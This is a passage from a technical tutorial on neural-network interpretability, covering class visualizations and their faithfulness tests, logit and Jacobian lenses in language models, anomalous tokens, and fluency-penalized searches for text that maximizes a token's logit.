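The raw correlations vary from layer to layer, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled them:

scaled similarity = (V − D) / (S − D)

The scaled similarity is (V − D) / (S − D), where S is the average similarity between photographs of the same class, D is the average between photographs of different classes, and V is the average between visualizations and photographs of the same class. Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph 0.20, and a cat visualization and a cat photograph 0.21. The scaled similarity is then 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1. A value of 1 means the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and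 a value of 0 means it resembles them no more than an airplane photograph does.

The scaled similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Using cosine similarity or ordinary correlation instead of ranks gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

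#### Unusual images in general

Because visualizations look very unlike photographs, Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unusual image would fail the test. They replaced the two baselines, S and D, with measurements on two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still had much more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph of its class did.

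Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore does not produce the result. But as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, visualizations may differ from ImageNet photographs much more than NINCO's photographs do, so the control does not completely rule out the visualizations' strangeness as an explanation.

The test is also sensitive to where an object's parts appear. In the largest layer, it compared 802,816 activations (64 channels at 112 × 112 positions). An image with all the right parts of a cat in unusual places could get a low similarity even if it activated the right channels. The rescaling allows for differences in layout between photographs of the same class, but class visualizations often repeat or scatter an object's parts. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

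#### The rise in the later layers

Some similarity in the network's last layers is unavoidable, because a search for a high logit favors penultimate activations with positive weights, and photographs of the class tend to raise the same ones. In the toy network, a cat photograph had activations of 2 for fur, 1 for straight edges and 0 for windows, and the best input under the penalty was (4, −2, 0). The rank correlation between the two is 0.5. If a photograph of a house has activations of 0, 1 and 2, its rank correlation with the best input is −0.5. The best input resembles the cat because the search maximized the cat logit, and a fooling image could resemble the cat for the same reason.

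Because the rise begins well before the last layer, it suggests that visualizations and photographs activate some of the same later units that contribute to the class score. But similar activations in a late layer can come from different activations below it, so they do not show that the network processes both kinds of image in the same way.

The location of the similarity matters because people look at the pixels, at the opposite end of the network. A visualization could use a pattern that no photograph of a terrier contains to activate a dog-face detector that contributes to the "terrier" score. The image would then reflect which late units matter but mislead people about what activates them in photographs.

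### A method that starts from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) put a different kind of search through the same kind of test. It starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for the image x that maximizes

z_c(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖

Here a(·) is the list of activations in an early layer, and τ is a random crop with added noise, applied identically to both images. The first term raises the class logit, and the second keeps the early activations close to those of the photograph. The method also searches in Fourier space and averages over 16 random alterations at each step.

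Ordinary visualizations did poorly again. The altered photographs, however, had activations that correlated more strongly with those of photographs of the class than the activations of those photographs did with one another. With no penalty, the search moved toward images like ordinary visualizations. With a very strong penalty, the activations stayed close to natural ones in the early layers but matched the class less well in later layers, so a moderate penalty weight λ worked best.

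Part of this success comes from the method itself, because the search begins with a photograph and the penalty keeps its early activations close to their original values. An image can also score higher than real photographs without being a better explanation. Suppose the activations of every cat photograph are the sum of a pattern common to cats and an equally strong pattern unique to that photograph. Two cat photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If an altered photograph doubles the common pattern and keeps the rest, its correlation with other cat photographs is 2 / √(5 × 2), or about 0.63, so exaggerating the class features is enough to score higher than real photographs.

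The method can also add features that the network did not detect in the photograph. In one example, a photograph of an iguana lowered the "school bus" logit more than most others. When the search raised that logit, it made large changes to the image, which could suggest that the network had detected bus-like features in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore uses a heatmap to make the unimportant parts of the image transparent. It scales the heatmap using many photographs instead of one to avoid exaggerating weak evidence.

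A small experiment tested whether these images help people tell which of two similar photographs strongly activates an internal feature. Participants were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with photographs that highly activated the feature, and 58.4% with the altered photographs. The paper reports a statistically significant benefit, but the altered photographs beat the highly activating ones by only 2.5 points, half the standard error of either average.

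Passing the layer test is necessary for a faithful visualization but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network trained on photographs in which cows always appear on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the test but mislead anyone who concluded from it that the unit responds to cows.

### What a maximum can tell in principle

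Better search methods might fix some of these problems. But even a perfect search returns only the point where a score is highest, and Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such a point. They treat a unit or a class score as a function f from images to numbers, and suppose that someone knows the following four things:

- the input where f is highest, and its value there, f_max
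- the input where f is lowest, and its value there, f_min

With no further information, one can guess (f_max + f_min) / 2 for every other input, with an error of at most half the range, (f_max − f_min) / 2. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule that predicts from the four facts, and any function f, there is another function with the same four facts for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This remains true even if f is known to be a neural network, piecewise linear, or increasing.

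Two curves illustrate the proof. Let x be the amount of fur in an image, between 0 and 1. One classifier's cat score is A(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), and another's is B(x) = min(1, 2x). A small ReLU network can compute either function.

| Amount of fur | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers give their lowest score to an animal with no fur and their highest to one with the maximum amount, so a picture with maximum fur is a correct class visualization for both. An animal with half as much fur scores 0 on A and 1 on B. Guessing 0.5 for that animal's score is off by 0.5 for both classifiers, and any other guess is further off for one of them. B also reaches its maximum at smaller amounts of fur, but making its score rise very slightly over the range where it is flat would make the peak unique and hardly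 change the argument.

One cannot even tell whether the score at 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this weaker prediction is also impossible in general.

#### Assumptions that help

Knowing how quickly the score can change makes a visualization more informative if the limit is tight enough. If the cat score could never rise by more than 1 per unit of fur, only a straight line would fit the two extremes, so the visualization would determine the whole function. A limit of 2 would not help, since both curves satisfy it. Adversarial training discourages rapid changes near photographs, which may partly explain why synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 helped people more, although the human experiment did not test this.

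Constant functions and weighted sums of a single input are also completely predictable. If each input must stay between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of two or more inputs is not always predictable. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0.

The search with a penalty on intense pixels does better in this case. Without the bounds, its best input is w_c / (2λ), which shows the relative sizes of all the weights. Geirhos and colleagues also mention that a penalty could make predictions reliable for weighted sums. For a deep network, though, the best input shows at most the weights near that one point.

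#### Trained networks are not arbitrary

The theorem describes the worst case, but a network trained on photographs isn't chosen to mislead the person studying it. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are simple curves that a network could easily learn. They also extend the theorem to networks trained to minimize their average error, but this version allows any training data, including data constructed to produce curve A or curve B. It doesn't show that training on ImageNet produces such a pair of classifiers, and they leave open how often their counterexamples occur in practice.

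The theorem also measures error at the single worst input, so a rule could predict nearly every photograph correctly and still violate the guarantee because of one strange image. The theorem therefore rules out claims that a maximum is enough on its own, but it does not show how misleading a typical class visualization is.

People got 82% right with synthetic images in the first human study. This does not contradict the theorem, because a person's guesses can be right for one network and wrong for another with the same visualizations. People also make assumptions that the theorem leaves out, such as what animals look like and that similar photographs tend to get similar scores. The human experiments are the better guide to how much these assumptions help. The assumptions were useful at the extremes and almost useless at the 99th percentile, where knowing a function's maximum barely helps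 predict its value.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether units that behave more like weighted sums are easier to understand. They started searches from photographs that strongly activated 84 units of GoogLeNet and measured the angle between successive gradients, which would be zero for a weighted sum. Units with smaller angles in the first steps tended to score higher in the 2023 human experiment (the rank correlation between angle and score was −0.36). The correlation weakened when they included the whole search, and a second measure of the search path's straightness was uncorrelated with the human scores (0.02). They call this evidence preliminary.

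### Exploring with visualizations and confirming by other means

Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm what it does. They recommend combining visualizations with photographs and other methods, and applying the layer test to every new search method. They also showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualizations no longer match its behavior on photographs.

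Highly activating photographs pass the layer test by definition, but they share a limitation with a maximum, because two functions can agree on their ten highest photographs and differ on others. Photographs above a cutoff also tend to lie just above it, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them and make a feature seem to mean something else.

It helps to see what a feature ignores as well as what activates it. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of evidence help a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict how strongly the internal features of vision networks activate. In each test, the model saw two new photographs that the network represented in almost the same way overall but with very different activations for one feature, and it had to pick the photograph with the higher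 activation. The researchers selected 1,000 features extracted with sparse autoencoders. The table shows the accuracy for features of DINOv3 on photographs of birds, cars and the ImageNet classes.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-activation photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| High-activation photographs and edited images | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
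| High- and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

To make the edited images, Gu and colleagues raised or lowered one feature inside the network and used a separate decoder to turn the changed activations back into a picture. Edited images can isolate a single feature better than photographs can, for instance when one feature responds to the color of a patch of plumage and another to its texture. The edited images improved the predictions for birds and cars but made them slightly worse on ImageNet, where the classes are broader. Low-activation photographs improved the predictions on all three, and by more than the edited images did. Borowski and colleagues had similarly found that people did better when they saw images with the lowest activations alongside those with the highest.

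## Language models: when the classes are words

A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token in a text, and its classes are the tokens in a fixed vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens. Its largest version has 1,600 penultimate activations, so its last layer consists of 50,257 class weight vectors with 1,600 numbers each, or about 80 million weights. A softmax turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position in a text, and the correct answer is the token that comes next, so training needs no labels from people.

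GPT-2's class weight vectors cannot form the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse, because that would need at least 50,256 activations and GPT-2 has far fewer. Some tokens are also much more common than others. If one token is 100,000 times as common as another, the prior alone makes its logit larger by log 100,000, or about 11.5. Most language models also rescale the penultimate activations to a standard size before the last layer, so multiplying them all by ten before this step doesn't raise any logit, as with CLIP's cosine.

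### Splitting a logit by layer

A transformer keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The list starts as the token's embedding, a set of numbers that the model stores for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. The model computes each logit by taking the dot product of the final list with that class's weight vector, so each logit is also a sum, with one part from the embedding and one from each layer.

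Suppose the toy network is a language model with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "house", the same weights as before and no rescaling. An embedding and two layers produce its penultimate activations (2, 1, 0):

| Source | Adds to the activations | Part of "cat" logit | Part of "dog" logit | Part of "house" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
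| Layer 2 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Total | (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | −1 |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this calculation direct logit attribution and applies it to whole layers and to single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions.

Both layers add 2 to the "cat" logit, but layer 2 also lowers the "house" logit by 3. Layer 2 therefore contributes 5 to the lead of "cat" over "house", while layer 1 contributes only 1. If we center each layer's contributions by subtracting their average over the three tokens, the contribution to "cat" becomes 0.5 for layer 1 and 1.83 for layer 2.

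The method counts only direct contributions. If layer 2 lowers "house" only because layer 1 raised the third activation, the method still attributes that decrease entirely to layer 2. In a real model, the parts also add up to the logit only if we hold the rescaling fixed at its value for the final sum.

### The logit lens

Adding up the rows from the top gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped early. After layer 1, the toy activations are (1, 1, 1) and the logits are 1, 1 and 2, so the top token is "house". After layer 2, it is "cat". The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

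In GPT-2, the first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right kind and then better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an", for example, early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". Some predictions formed much later. When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the lens to find the late layers that lower the logit of the correct count in models that count characters.

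The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute the same predictions, but the lens would then give nonsense. Such rotations are unlikely because each layer only adds to what is already there, and weight decay favors many small changes over a few large ones. Even so, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families.

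That paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to convert that layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens raised the accuracy of decoding middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36.

#### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to match the model's final prediction creates a new problem, because the lens can learn to guess the answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, show this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They propose a lens that isn't trained on the model's predictions. Leaving out the rescaling, its score for token c at layer ℓ is

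h_ℓ·(average of ∇z_c)

where h_ℓ is the layer's activations and the gradient is taken with respect to them. Activation atlases use the same product for a single image. Here the gradient is an average over 1,000 prompts, and it includes the effect on later tokens as well as on the next one. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives they average.

In a comparison of the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one question had the answer "red" and required the model to work out first that it was about Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red", in that order from lower to higher layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward and missed the intermediate steps.

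The Jacobian lens recovered the intermediate word most reliably on all six sets of prompts where that word was known, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens was the least reliable, yet it was the best at predicting the model's final output, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. How well a lens predicts the output is therefore a poor test of whether it shows intermediate steps.

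A lens reading is only a correlation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes about the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore deleted each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the activations. On multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as deleting the other lenses' directions.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced the core results on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but its author expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, as its title indicates, did not reproduce the results on the much older GPT-2. The lens works one token at a time, so "blackmail" appeared only as the fragments "black" and "ext".

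#### Information that a lens misses

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector to a Llama model's activations made it correctly name the capital of a given country 88.0% of the time, but the logit lens and the tuned lens both scored only 5.6%. Failing to find a word with these lenses is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Later layers may also overwrite a word that the lenses do find, as *PatchLens* (2026) warns and as happened to "house" in the toy model.

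#### The same method in vision transformers

A vision transformer for classification usually has an extra position, the CLS token, whose final activations feed the last layer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the last layer of a ViT-B/16 to this token's activations at every earlier layer. They had trained copies of the network further on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet photographs. Training on the most heavily blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%.

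Among photographs for which the correct class ranked first at some layer, it reached first place at an earlier layer after the extra training, especially for blur. Gao and colleagues conclude that the network can identify the class earlier. But they used the uncorrected lens, so the extra training may instead have brought the middle layers' coordinates closer to those of the last layer.

### Why gradient ascent fails on text

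Searching for the text that most raises a token's logit is the language-model counterpart of class visualization. The search is difficult because text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Trying every text is also impossible, since 12 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10⁵⁶ sequences.

Back-propagation does give a gradient for the embeddings, so gradient ascent can change them in small steps. But the result is usually a list of numbers that isn't any token's embedding, and replacing it with the nearest token can lose everything the search gained. Suppose each embedding were a single number, and three tokens had embeddings of 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 4, 1 and 2. If the score reaches its peak of 10 at an embedding of 1.9, the search ends there, and the nearest token is the one at 1, which has the lowest score of the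 three.

### Embedding searches and anomalous tokens

One solution is to keep the embeddings close to real tokens throughout the search. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) did this in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* by penalizing distance from real tokens and repeatedly pulling the embeddings back toward them. They report that the method reliably found prompts that led GPT models to a chosen continuation. As with images, the search selected prompts for high scores, not realism.

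The method depends on related tokens having similar embeddings. To explore this, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the embeddings into clusters and found the token nearest each cluster's center. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J, an open model, many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all the embeddings.

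When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens that ChatGPT failed to repeat correctly. About 241 were fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so produced evasions, unrelated words or insults. By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT no longer behaved this way.

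Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the vocabulary came from a broad collection of web text, including online shops, game logs and Reddit, but that the models trained on more carefully selected text, in which some tokens would hardly have appeared. A later review on the same page treats this as the established explanation.

The training error explains why models could hardly produce such tokens. A token that never appears is never the correct class, so each training text only lowers its logit a little. Unseen tokens also get nearly identical updates, which may be why their embeddings lie close together in GPT-2, where embeddings and class weight vectors are the same numbers. This doesn't explain why the embeddings were near the overall average in GPT-J but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2, and Rumbelow and Watkins had no good explanation for this either.

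Similar tokens have turned up in newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and r1 in January 2025.

### Swapping tokens under a fluency penalty

The other solution is to use only real tokens and swap them one at a time. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, look for the text t of n tokens that maximizes

f(t) + (λ/n) log p(t)

Here f(t) is the score under study, and p(t) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text t. The second term is a fluency penalty that discourages gibberish, so it serves the same purpose as an image prior. For a target token, f is its logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

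If f were the log-probability of the target token and λ were n, the objective would be the log-probability of the text followed by that token. The search would look for the most natural passage that ends in, say, "dog". A smaller λ moves the search toward texts that have a higher score but are less natural.

The experiments used Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, both for the score and for the penalty:

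1. Start from eight random texts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible swap with the gradient g at each position. Replacing token a with token b changes the objective by roughly g·(e_b − e_a), where e_a and e_b are their embeddings. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text, each with one random swap from this shortlist, and run all 256 through the model. The estimate is unreliable over the distance between two tokens, so this step measures the real effect.
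4. For each value of λ, keep the variant with the highest objective. Repeat 300 times, restarting from a single surviving text every 30 rounds.

The search rejected any text that contained the target word, because otherwise it often just repeated the word. These are some of the results:

| Target | Lead over strongest rival | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
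| dog | 3.59 | 341 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| AI | 2.85 | 128 | understand Mori's code. It's data, everything an |
| grand | 3.48 | 115 | Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its |
| grand | 4.87 | 1,481 | Care Store of Broad Fair Holdings Kona, speaks during its |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. For 12-token passages from Pythia's training data, a perplexity of 121 is one standard deviation above average on a log scale, so the more natural texts here are unusual but not extreme. A positive lead means the target is the model's top prediction.

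Some of the texts contain words related to the target, such as "canine", but others mainly create a context that the target is likely to follow. The "grand" text doesn't mention grandeur. It probably works because a speaker at a new shopping center is likely to be there for its "grand opening". The class "grand" consists of the contexts that the word follows, so its strongest input need not describe the word's meaning.

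#### Searching or scanning text

Thompson and colleagues compared their search with a large collection of text, this time targeting internal units and directions instead of token logits. One unit responded to phrases such as "for example". The search found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which activate the unit strongly and would be very hard to find in ordinary text. But the maximum activation across 60 runs for this unit ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run can reach less than a quarter of the highest value found.

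They also tried to align the activations with random directions. The search reached higher alignments than a scan of 100 million tokens of text, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only reasonably natural texts from the search.

#### Successors

A search that swaps one token at a time often gets stuck. If a word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone makes the text less natural, even when changing both would improve it.

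*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to make larger changes to the text. One periodically uses a language model to rewrite the best texts so far. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the score and uses a text diffusion model to fill in the rest. Both balanced score and fluency better than the original method.

In one test, the search rewrites a sentence in a short story to make one word more likely than another, measured by the difference between their logits. To make a hiker "injured" instead of "triumphant", the original method produced "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." In another story, economists judge a healthcare plan to be "rash" or "sound". The search raised the logit for "rash" with a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever. This sentence used the medical meaning of "rash", which shares a token with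 the meaning the story needed.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that the starting text strongly affects the result. Their method therefore builds starting texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the highest-scoring texts as they grow. It then combines gradient-guided swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions, and maintains separate groups of texts so that they don't all converge on the same one. On internal features of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, it consistently beat three earlier methods, including that of Thompson and colleagues. The tests did not cover token logits, but the method can target any direction in the activations, including a token's class weight vector.
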